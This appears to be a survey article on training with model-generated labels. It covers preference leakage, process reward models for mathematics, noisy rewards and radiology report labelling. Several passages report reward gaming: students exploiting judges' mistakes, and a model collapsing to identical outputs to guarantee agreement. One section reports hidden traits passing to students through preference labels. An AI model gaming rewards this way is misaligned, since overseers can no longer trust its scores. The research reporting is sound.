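The gap in quality between the two answers has to be large enough, and the answers should not be too far from the student's level. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. A pairing whose better answers came from a model much weaker than the student gave only a small gain. Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. In those runs, training lowered the probability of both answers, which Geng and colleagues suspect does harm when both are much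 better than the student's own.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong student outperforms its weak teacher. They used the weak model as a stand-in for people supervising future models whose work they could no longer judge reliably. The experiments covered classification and reward modelling. Tao and Li note that students trained on weak labels still performed noticeably worse than those trained on human labels.

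Tao and Li argue that accuracy on human preference labels is a poor measure because those labels are unreliable, and that the deficit disappears when one scores the answers a trained model writes. They also found that the student trained on OPT-125M's labels wrote answers more like those of the human-labelled student than those of OPT-125M, so it was not simply copying its annotator.

Other results limit the claim. Merdjanovska and colleagues' entity taggers only matched their annotator, and Rathi and Radford's strong classifier did worse than its weak teacher on whole documents. Afzali and colleagues found that confidence-weighted labels beat human labels on dialogue by 9.9 points for a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 1.8 points for one with 14 billion. A larger student has less room to improve, but the trend is a concern for a method meant to train models much stronger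 than their annotators.

These preference experiments also differ from the case that motivated Burns and colleagues, in which people cannot judge the answers. OPT-125M was a useful annotator because it learned from thousands of labels by people who could judge the replies reasonably well. Such labels would be unavailable if nobody could judge the answers.

### Does a larger annotator help?

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper by Google researchers, reported that larger models agree with people more often. On summaries, the largest version of PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time, a smaller version 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. Smaller models were also more affected by the order of the two answers. The researchers noted that an expensive annotator may still be affordable because it labels each pair only once.

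Better agreement did not clearly produce better students in Tao and Li's experiments. The OPT-1.3B student scored 4.84 with OPT-125M as annotator, 4.78 with OPT-1.3B, 4.91 with Llama-3-8B and 4.52 with GPT-4. GPT-4 was the only annotator that had not trained on the dataset's human labels, so these results are better evidence for the value of learning the task than for the effect of annotator size.

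Newer studies use a model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. This is a related but harder test, because the student can exploit the annotator's mistakes.

- In *RANGER* (2026), which trained an agent to search for information, replacing a 24-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one made the agent much worse. A 128-billion-parameter judge was only marginally better than the 24-billion one. The smallest judge was also the most generous.
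- In *QUBRIC* (2026), where judges apply detailed rubrics, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained models about as well as a 235-billion-parameter judge or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.
- In *EvoLM* (2026), accuracy on a test of judging rose from 34.0% for a 0.6-billion-parameter judge to 62.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one, but a judge with 1.7 billion parameters produced the best student. The student's training included writing the rubrics, and weaker judges may have forced it to write clearer ones.

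Using a larger annotator seems to help up to a certain size, which depends on how hard the comparison is and is lower when the rubric is clear. A developer can find that size only by training student models on labels from more than one annotator.

### When the annotator and the judge are related

Developers often use another language model to evaluate the finished model. If that judge is related to the annotator, it may reward patterns that the finished model learned in training. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by fine-tuning student models, each on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, and then using the same three models to judge the students.

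The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rating is 10 points, or 20%, above it. The score averages this excess with Gemini's excess for its own student. It was 23.6% for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

| Relationship or training method | Leakage score |
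|---|---|
| Same model wrote the answers and judged | 23.6% |
| Answers came from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Judge from the same series as the model that wrote the answers | 8.9% |
| Judge from the same family but another series | 2.8% |
| Same model supplied only preference labels, for DPO | 5.2% |

Much of the leakage comes from style. Rewriting the students' answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for one pair of models from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased would not reveal the problem.

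Preference labels caused far less leakage than written answers, probably because an annotator choosing between two answers can only pick from existing styles. But the 5.2% figure comes from one pair of annotators and is the average of 7.7% on one benchmark and 2.7% on another. A developer comparing two cheap annotators on a win-rate difference of a few points should use a judge from a model family unrelated to either, because the judge may otherwise favour the annotator it is more closely related to.

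### Traits that pass through bare labels

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student through data that never mentions the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a common, lightweight fine-tuning method.

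In that experiment the teacher wrote the training text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels alone are enough. An unbiased Qwen 2.5 7B student wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal. The researchers calculated how much that instruction changed the probability the judge gave to each sequence, then labelled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

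They trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed, then asked both for their favourite animal in 50 differently worded questions. When the animal was a lion, the first student gave it a higher probability than the second did on 96% of the questions. The figure was 82% for a cat and 52% for a panda, the latter no better than chance. So bare labels can carry a trait, at least for some animals, when both models are copies of one another and the labels come from the judge's internal probabilities.

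The evidence is much weaker for ordinary annotation, in which a model reads two answers and picks the better one. Magistrali and colleagues labelled pairs this way and got inconsistent results, often in the wrong direction. With the cat-loving judge, the student trained on reversed labels gave the cat a higher probability on every question.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when a judge's scores served as rewards. The students wrote only numbers or invented syllables, and the judge's score was again a probability, not a stated verdict. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, animals and type of text, 17 showed a clear transfer. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the animal the student actually named hardly changed. Judges that favoured rude or harsh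 answers also made the student's answers somewhat ruder or harsher.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and the student came from different model families, though they warn that this does not prove there was none. Choosing an annotator from another family is still an easy precaution, and checking agreement with human labels would not show that it was needed.

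## Step-by-step correctness labels for mathematical reasoning

A preference label covers a whole answer, but in mathematics an annotator can also label each step of a solution, which shows where the reasoning went wrong. A process reward model learns from such labels to score each step between 0 and 1, while an outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. If the steps score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20, a developer can rate the solution by the lowest score, 0.20, or by the product, 0.19. Developers use these ratings to choose among several attempts at a problem or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

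A program can check a final answer against an answer key, but step labels are expensive because someone has to follow the mathematics line by line to find the first wrong step. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels marking steps in GPT-4's solutions as good, neutral or bad. A model trained with these labels solved 78% of a representative sample from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Step labels worked better than labels on final answers alone.

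### Labels from sampled completions

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human annotators with a solver, a language model that finishes partial solutions. The solver completes the solution several times from each step, and a program compares the final answers with the answer key. The method marks a step as correct under the "hard" label if any completion reaches the right answer, while the "soft" label is the share of completions that do.

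Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 15 pens, which leaves 81. A solution begins with the false step "12 × 8 = 98". In five of eight completions, the solver continues from 98 and answers 83. In the other three, it redoes the multiplication and answers 81. The false step gets a hard label of "correct" and a soft label of 3/8. A rule that required at least half the completions to succeed would have rejected the step.

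The first step of a solution to a difficult geometry problem might draw the right extra line, but if the solver can't use that line, all eight completions may end in wrong answers. The hard label then marks the correct step as wrong, and the soft label is 0.

If the solver reaches the right answer from a step with probability p, the chance that at least one of n completions succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

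If each completion has probability p = 0.1 of reaching the correct answer, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four completions, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. The formula is the same for correct and incorrect steps, so adding completions causes more steps of both kinds to be labelled correct.

Wang, Li and colleagues checked the hard labels against 160 steps they labelled by hand from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. With a 70-billion-parameter solver, the hard labels were right 86% of the time at four completions, but less often with more completions because false positives increased. The labels they trained on were probably worse, because a 7-billion-parameter solver produced them and about 60% of the solutions were for the harder MATH problems.

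Even so, the labels were useful. Reinforcement learning with step rewards raised Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Rewards from an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. Reward models trained on the sampled labels were also better at selecting among many attempts at MATH problems than those trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest this was because they had four times as much data and their labels covered solutions from models like the ones they were testing.

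### Other cheap step labels

Sampling requires a known final answer, which a proof doesn't have. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid reasoning, and marks the step as correct if the checker accepts the translation. Lean checks the formal version strictly, but the translation can be faulty. In one example, a step used a true fact about divisibility, but the checker rejected it because the translation used a library theorem in a form that the installed version did not accept.

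The meaning of "first wrong step" also depends on the rubric. LeanPRM's labels mark the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a widely used test of finding mistakes in solutions, counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. A model trained on LeanPRM's stricter labels will therefore often flag an earlier step than the one ProcessBench marks.

Audits of cheap step labels outside mathematics found error rates similar to Math-Shepherd's. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) checked 450 sampled labels by hand and corrected 46, or 10%. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for information, used a language model to judge each step, and the judge's labels matched human labels 84% of the time. A second audit compared the judge's labels with those of a leading language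 model, and agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.82 on steps that gave an answer to 0.12 on steps of pure reasoning. Only a tenth of the steps in that audit were pure reasoning, but nearly all steps in mathematics are.

### Sampled, judged and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared the main kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets. Two had sampled labels, one from Math-Shepherd and one of the team's own. For the third, Qwen2.5-72B judged each step of the solutions in the team's own dataset. The fourth was PRM800K.

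They tested each process reward model in two ways. In the first, the model chose the best of eight attempts at each problem from seven benchmarks, and its score was the share of chosen attempts with the right final answer. In the second, ProcessBench, the model had to locate the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

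| Labels | Training samples | Best of eight | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Sampled (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels were clearly the best for locating mistakes, even though the human-labeled set was less than a third the size of the Qwen team's own set. But the human labels covered different solutions, so only the comparison between the Qwen team's sampled and judged labels isolates the effect of the annotator.

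The results for easy and hard problems show how the sampled labels fail. Omni-MATH is the hardest part of ProcessBench.

| Labels | GSM8K: mistakes located | GSM8K: correct solutions accepted | Omni-MATH: mistakes located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled (Math-Shepherd) | 46.4% | 95.9% | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Sampled (Qwen team) | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 54.4% |
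| Judged by Qwen2.5-72B | 44.0% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% |

On GSM8K, the Qwen team's sampled labels gave the best combined score of the four, but on Omni-MATH, the model trained on them reported a mistake in almost half of the correct solutions. The geometry example would lead us to expect this, because a solver often fails to finish a hard problem even from a correct step. By contrast, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted nearly everything and located only one in every 25 mistakes.

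### Why the two tests disagree

The two tests rank the Qwen team's sampled labels, the judged labels and the human labels in opposite orders. The best-of-eight test scores only the final answer. Language models often reach a right answer through a flawed step, especially on hard problems, so a reward model that catches the flaw may reject an attempt that would have scored a point. Zhang and colleagues found that, among ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, the model trained on PRM800K located the mistake in 38.2% and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels in 3.8%.

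A sampled label estimates whether the solver will succeed from a given step, which is close to what best-of-eight measures. The best way to combine step scores also depends on what the labels estimate. With sampled labels, using only the last step's score worked better than using the product or the minimum, but it worked worse with judged and human labels.

Only 1.6 points separate the highest and lowest scores in the best-of-eight ranking, and none of the four models did better than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2. The same models' scores span almost 28 points on ProcessBench, which makes it a much more informative test of label quality.

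### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

The solver and the judge mislabel steps for different reasons. The solver does so when it recovers from an error or can't finish the solution, and the judge does so when it misreads an argument. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found no error.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A model trained on those solutions did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judged labels. The filter therefore reduced the amount of training data needed, but labelling cost more than with the judge alone, because both methods had to label every solution first.

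The benefit was easier to see on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues sampled labels for 3 million solutions and kept 1.5 million after filtering. Hard and soft labels gave similar results on the full set, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered set. The researchers also varied the number of successful completions needed for a hard label to mark a step correct. Requiring one worked best, and results got worse as the requirement rose. Wrongly rejecting correct steps evidently did more harm than accepting false steps like the one in the pen example.

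The final 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.6 on best-of-eight and 73.5 on ProcessBench. It located mistakes better than the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, which had supplied the judged labels and scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when prompted directly. More data probably explains a good part of this gap, since training on the smaller filtered set had only matched training on the judged labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench without any special training. A developer today could get better judged labels by using a newer judge.

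### When training looks for the annotator's mistakes

A reward model's rare mistakes matter more when solutions are selected for high scores. If the model gives top marks to 1% of wrong solutions, the chance that at least one gets top marks is 8% among eight wrong attempts at a problem and 92% among 256. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, accuracy fell as 7-billion-parameter reward models chose from more candidates, but kept rising with 70-billion-parameter ones.

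Reinforcement learning also makes the solutions that the reward model overrates more common in the next round. Before reinforcement learning, using Math-Shepherd's reward model to choose among 256 attempts by Mistral-7B solved 37.3% of a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 35.1% for taking the most common answer. After Mistral-7B was trained on the reward model's scores, choosing by those scores solved 41.1%, and taking the most common answer solved 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues think the reward model was no longer good enough to judge the improved model. The improved model may also have learned to write solutions that the reward model overrates, though gaps this small could be partly chance.

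False positives are the greater worry here. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), which trained agents on rewards from models that read images and text, reports that false positives hurt performance more than false negatives did. Accepting a step after one successful completion produces more false positives as the solver gets better at recovering from mistakes. A rule that works well for training a reward model may therefore be riskier when its labels serve directly as rewards.

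Checking the reasoning can catch some attempts that an answer checker would wrongly reward. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model looks for the first mistake in each attempt during reinforcement learning. Its verdicts matched the answer checker's 85% to 90% of the time, and some of the mismatches were right answers whose reasoning the teacher rejected. These can't all count as teacher errors, because the checker tests only the final answer. But a teacher from Google's Gemma family matched the checker less often, which suggests it was less reliable.

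### How much noise can the rewards contain?

Most experiments on faulty rewards in mathematics have corrupted the check on the final answer, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported the result mentioned earlier, in which Qwen2.5-7B lost only a few points with 40% of rewards flipped. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on entirely random rewards, and its score on the MATH sample rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The first version of their paper also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding only wrong answers.

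Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined those supposedly wrong answers and found that many were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise the key's answer written in a different form. Using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the dataset. A model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points below one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

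Part of the dispute is about how to measure success. The same result is a gain of 24 points and a shortfall of 5 points from correct rewards, and removing the hidden right answers widened the shortfall to 9. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong, and the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, so they conclude that no level of noise is safe. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that results with up to 30% wrong answers stayed close to those with a clean key, and they called this robust. The two findings are compatible if a loss of a few points counts as "close".

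The kind of error in the answer key also matters. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that the model sometimes gives from those it never gives. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 50% of its attempts, gives one popular wrong answer in 30%, and various other wrong answers in 20%. The table applies J, the measure of signal strength from *Rate or Fate?*, to this example. J is the share of correct attempts that are rewarded minus the share of wrong attempts that are rewarded.

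| Fault | Right attempts rewarded | Wrong attempts rewarded | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 40% of rewards flipped at random | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| The key has an answer the model never gives | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| The key has the popular wrong answer | 0% | 60% | −0.6 |

Random flips leave J above zero, which explains why Lv and colleagues could make so many of them. If the answer marked correct is one the model never gives, every attempt gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Marking the model's most common wrong answer as correct teaches it to repeat its own mistake. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the model they trained, and during training it earned an average reward 149% higher on them than on correct answers.

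One of their results doesn't fit this account neatly. When they replaced every answer with a random whole number, which the model should seldom give, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Occasional lucky matches may explain the drop, because the training method gives a large weight to a rare success on a question.

### Why some models tolerate more noise

Rahman and colleagues also used each model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong, but Llama models got worse in those subjects at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. If answers counted as wrong were actually right as often as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang examined, the nominal 70% would be about 59%, but that would not explain the difference between the models.

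Rahman and colleagues attribute how well models tolerate wrong answers in training to what the models had learned beforehand. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost equally fast whatever share of the answers was wrong, so it could fit wrong answers as easily as right ones. It also often gave right answers that its written reasoning did not support. They then trained a base Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked solutions with full reasoning. The resulting model improved even when 70% of the answers in the later reward training were wrong. The mathematical text without the worked reasoning helped only modestly.

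Previous knowledge also helps to explain how Qwen could improve when trained with random rewards, which did little for Llama. *Spurious Rewards* argues that the training method limits the size of each update in a way that can strengthen the model's existing habits, so accuracy rises if those habits are good, even though the rewards carry no information. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen benchmark problems during pretraining, which makes such gains unreliable, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces how the training can trigger recall of memorised answers. Under either explanation, Qwen's results on a well-known mathematics benchmark are a poor guide to how much noise another model will tolerate.

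Removing the answer key entirely is even riskier. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded models for agreeing with their own most common answer, only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics improved. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, but collapsed after 500 steps as it learned to guarantee agreement by giving the same output every time.

The errors in real datasets look more like the harmful kind. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and had one person correct each faulty query and another verify the correction. They changed 62% of the examples. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. A training method designed to compensate for noisy rewards did not consistently help. That method assumes errors occur at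 random, but an ambiguous question tends to produce the same wrong query each time.

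## Work that used to need an expert: radiology reports and linguistic annotation

A radiologist writes a report on nearly every chest X-ray, so hospital archives already hold expert judgements on millions of images. An image classifier, a program that detects conditions in the picture itself, needs those judgements as labels rather than prose, with one label for each condition, such as "pleural effusion: present" for fluid around a lung. An annotator that extracts these labels from the reports saves radiologists from reviewing the images again.

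### From rules to small language models

The rule-based CheXpert labeller, released in 2019, searches a report for phrases that experts listed for each condition, checks for negations such as "no evidence of", and marks the condition as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. It labelled two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which together hold about 600,000 chest X-rays. Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers (2024) note in *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models* that such rules miss less common wordings and have trouble with complicated sentences. CheXbert (2020) instead uses BERT, an early small language model, trained on both rule-based labels and 1,687 reports that people had labelled.

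Open models that a hospital can run itself now extract information from radiology reports well. In *Who labels best?*, Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) compared annotators on 2,923 CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Radiologists had written the reports with a template of 14 fields, but could edit the text afterwards. A rule-based program, 22 language models and eight other radiologists then extracted the fields.

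| Annotator | Fields correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 98.5% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 94.2% | 0.86 |
| Radiologists | 99.5% | 0.92 |
| Falcon3, 10 billion parameters | 99.5% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.4% | 0.98 |
| Rules, with a language model where they fail | 99.8% | 0.99 |

The smallest Qwen3 model had a higher F1 score than the rules but got nearly four times as many fields wrong. The radiologists and Falcon3 were right equally often, but their F1 scores differed, probably because the radiologists' few mistakes fell on rare values more often than Falcon3's did.

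One radiologist would have needed about 32 hours for all the reports. The combined method typically took one hour, because only 14% of the reports had a field that the rules couldn't parse. The test favoured the combined method, since Fink and colleagues used the rules' output as the reference label wherever that output fitted the template. They checked 400 of those labels and found no mistakes, so the advantage is probably small. The rules would work much less well on free text.

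The 227,827 reports in MIMIC-CXR would take about 2,500 hours to label at the radiologists' pace of 40 seconds a report, and probably longer because they are free text. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *ChestPheNoT* for such reports by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 22,000 MIMIC-CXR reports. CheXbert supplied the labels, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model picked out the words in the report that supported each one. The smaller models learned to return both, so a reader can check each label against the quoted words. The table gives F1 scores for identifying conditions reported as present, with human labels as the reference.

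| Annotator | MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXpert's definitions | MIMIC-CXR reports, other definitions | Another institution, other definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert rules | 83.6 | 70.9 | 78.6 |
| CheXbert (teacher) | 88.1 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 56.5 | 59.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 84.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 82.7 | 79.9 | 78.1 |

The 3B student did worse than its teacher on reports like those it had trained on, but slightly better than the teacher on reports from another institution. It was weakest on findings the radiologist was unsure about. On the other institution's reports, it gave the right label with a relevant quotation for only 12.5% of these, compared with 81% of the findings that were present.

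Hospitals have reasons besides cost to use small models. They are often not allowed to send patient data off site, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues point out that even the anonymised MIMIC-CXR reports come with terms that restrict the use of cloud models. The 3B student needs about 6 gigabytes of memory, so it fits on one ordinary graphics card. University Hospital Bonn's *From text to structured information securely with AI* (2025) reports that commercial models had no advantage over the best open ones. After training on more than 3,500 labelled reports, a model 1,200 times smaller than the largest open one did about as well. Results were similar on a narrower task in *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025), where an open 20-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.832 for GPT-4o and 0.846 for agreement between people.

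### Whether better labels improve the image classifier

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Fink and colleagues trained an image classifier on their labels, but three earlier studies compared classifiers trained on different labels. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) used the CheXpert images in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*, and Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR. *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning* (2023) tested a classifier only for pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and can collapse a lung.

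The table gives each classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Images | Rule-based labels | Labels from a trained text model | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, eight conditions | 0.83 | 0.83 (CheXbert) | 0.87 (VisualCheXbert) |
| German reports, pneumothorax | 0.858 | 0.939 | 0.934 (manual) |
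| MIMIC-CXR, several conditions | 0.899 | 0.912 (CheXbert) | 0.923 (70-billion-parameter language model) |

Better labels helped most in the German study, where the rules handled negation badly, with an F1 of 0.51 compared with 0.89 for the trained model. Reports often mention a pneumothorax only to rule it out, so a program that misses the negation will label healthy lungs as collapsed. Training that model took 1,000 hand-labelled reports, and its labels were as useful as manual ones for training the classifier.

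The gain on MIMIC-CXR was smaller, and much of it came from extra information. The language model also recorded where a finding was and how likely the radiologist thought it was. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues left out findings described only as "stable", since the word compares a finding with the last X-ray without indicating whether the condition is present. Without these refinements, and with a simpler prompt, the AUC was 0.915, barely above the 0.912 with CheXbert's labels.

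The improvement for pneumonia was larger than the average. On X-rays that radiologists had checked for it, CheXbert's labels reached an F1 of 0.38 and the language model's reached 0.63. The classifier's AUC rose from 0.799 to 0.842. For pneumothorax, CheXbert's labels were more accurate, yet the classifier trained on the language model's labels did slightly better. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that the language model's mistakes may have been on borderline cases, or that the extra information made up for them.

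*GreenRFM* (2026) made a more recent comparison, using CT scans. It trained one image model on labels from Doubao, a language model from ByteDance, and another on the dataset's official labels. The model trained on Doubao's labels scored 1.5 to 9.2 points higher on five of six measures and tied on the sixth. Where both sets gave a definite label, they agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.94), so the gain probably came from findings that the official labels had left uncertain or blank and Doubao had filled in.

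In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), the labels GPT-4o extracted from reports on arm X-rays were 98% to 99% correct, and classifiers trained on them performed well. But the study included no classifier trained on human labels, so we don't know how much the remaining errors reduced performance.

### When the report and the image disagree

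An annotator can read a report correctly and still give the image a wrong label. For *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), radiologists re-examined 1,000 chest X-rays, most of them chosen because the report mentioned a finding. In 24% of cases, the label from the report was "normal" but the radiologists found an abnormality in the image. In another 20%, the label was "abnormal" but they found none.

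In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured how well labels taken from radiology reports agreed with labels taken from the X-rays themselves. Five radiologists voted on each of 500 X-rays without seeing the reports, and another radiologist labelled the reports without seeing the X-rays. Average agreement (kappa) over eight conditions was between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how uncertain findings were counted. Kappa was 0.74 for support devices such as tubes, but below 0.10 for a widened mediastinum, the central part of the chest that contains the heart.

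Some of this gap comes from how the labelling was set up. The rubric for reports required marking only the most specific condition, so a radiologist who marked an enlarged heart left "widened mediastinum" blank. In 223 of the 500 cases, the image label for a widened mediastinum was positive and the report label was not. The person labelling the reports also saw only the closing summary, which leaves out some findings from the body of the report. A better rubric and the full text would remove these disagreements.

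Other causes remain no matter how well the annotator reads the reports. Some reports are wrong. Reports on intensive care patients, who have repeated X-rays, often mention an enlarged heart only if it has changed. A radiologist who has seen the earlier images may also write "decreased pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) when the new image alone would not show enough fluid for a diagnosis.

Failing to mention enlarged hearts in reports causes systematic errors in the labels. If a classifier can recognise intensive-care X-rays by their tubes and wires, it could learn that hearts in such images are not enlarged.

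The gap probably explains why CheXbert's labels produced no better a classifier than the rule-based labels in the 2021 comparison. Measured against the image readings, both programs' labels had an average F1 of 0.53 when uncertain findings counted as present. The radiologist who labelled the same reports scored between 0.47 and 0.56. The rule-based labels already matched the image readings about as well as the radiologist's did, so labelling the reports more accurately could gain little.

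VisualCheXbert got past this limit by predicting what the image shows instead of recording what is written in the report. Jain, Nguyen and colleagues trained it on reports paired with the output of an image model. It can learn, for example, that a report of an enlarged heart usually goes with a widened mediastinum. Its average F1 against the image readings was 0.68, and its labels raised the classifier's AUC from 0.83 to 0.87. F1 for a widened mediastinum rose from 0.23 to 0.73, so part of the improvement comes from correcting the rubric. Pleural effusion showed no gain. Such a model can only guess from related findings, so it has no basis for predicting a condition that left no trace in the report.

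New readings of the images are also an imperfect standard. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared one radiologist's readings of 109 X-rays with the majority vote of three others and found an average F1 of 0.46 over four conditions. Labels that their language model extracted from the original reports scored 0.56 against the same votes. Extracted labels can therefore agree with a panel at least as well as another radiologist does, perhaps because the radiologist who wrote the report knew the patient's history.

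Comparing language models cannot reveal where a radiology report differs from the image, because the models all read the same report. *Med-AR* (2026) compared seven models before choosing Gemini 3 Flash to extend the labels of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. It advises against treating the new labels as verified image labels.

### Mandarin stories: the weaker model cost more

Linguists also need expert labels, usually for much smaller collections. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* uses stories from 207 people aged 3 to 88, who each told two based on pictures. An annotator checks each story for 17 elements, such as a character's goal, the attempt to reach it and the outcome. Two trained people and four models labelled the same 64 stories.

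| Annotator | Kappa with the human annotators | Cost for 64 stories | Time for 64 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.872 | not given | about 11 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.794 | ¥0.66 | 30 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.751 | ¥0.08 | 10 minutes |
| Qwen3-max-preview | 0.725 | free trial | 10 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, run locally | 0.530 | ¥50.61 | 38 hours |

The local model was the least accurate. It also cost 77 times as much as R1, because the researchers rented a graphics processor by the hour and the model ran at only about five tokens a second. A faster set-up would have cut the cost sharply, but running a model locally could have saved almost nothing, since R1 labelled all 414 stories in about three hours for less than ¥5, well under a dollar.

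The larger cost was the time people spent checking every file that R1 had labelled, about 21 hours. Labelling everything by hand would have taken an estimated 69 hours. If a weaker model's mistakes added ten seconds of checking per story, an expert would spend more than an extra hour on the work, and that time is worth far more than ¥5.

The 14-billion-parameter model did well where a story contained an obvious clue. Its kappa was 0.87 for phrases that set the time, such as "one day". For goals it was only 0.28, compared with 0.79 for R1. It labelled "He wanted to reach for the balloon" as an attempt, although "wanted" marks it as a goal. When a speaker mentioned that the child was carrying sausages, it recorded that the dog had noticed them.

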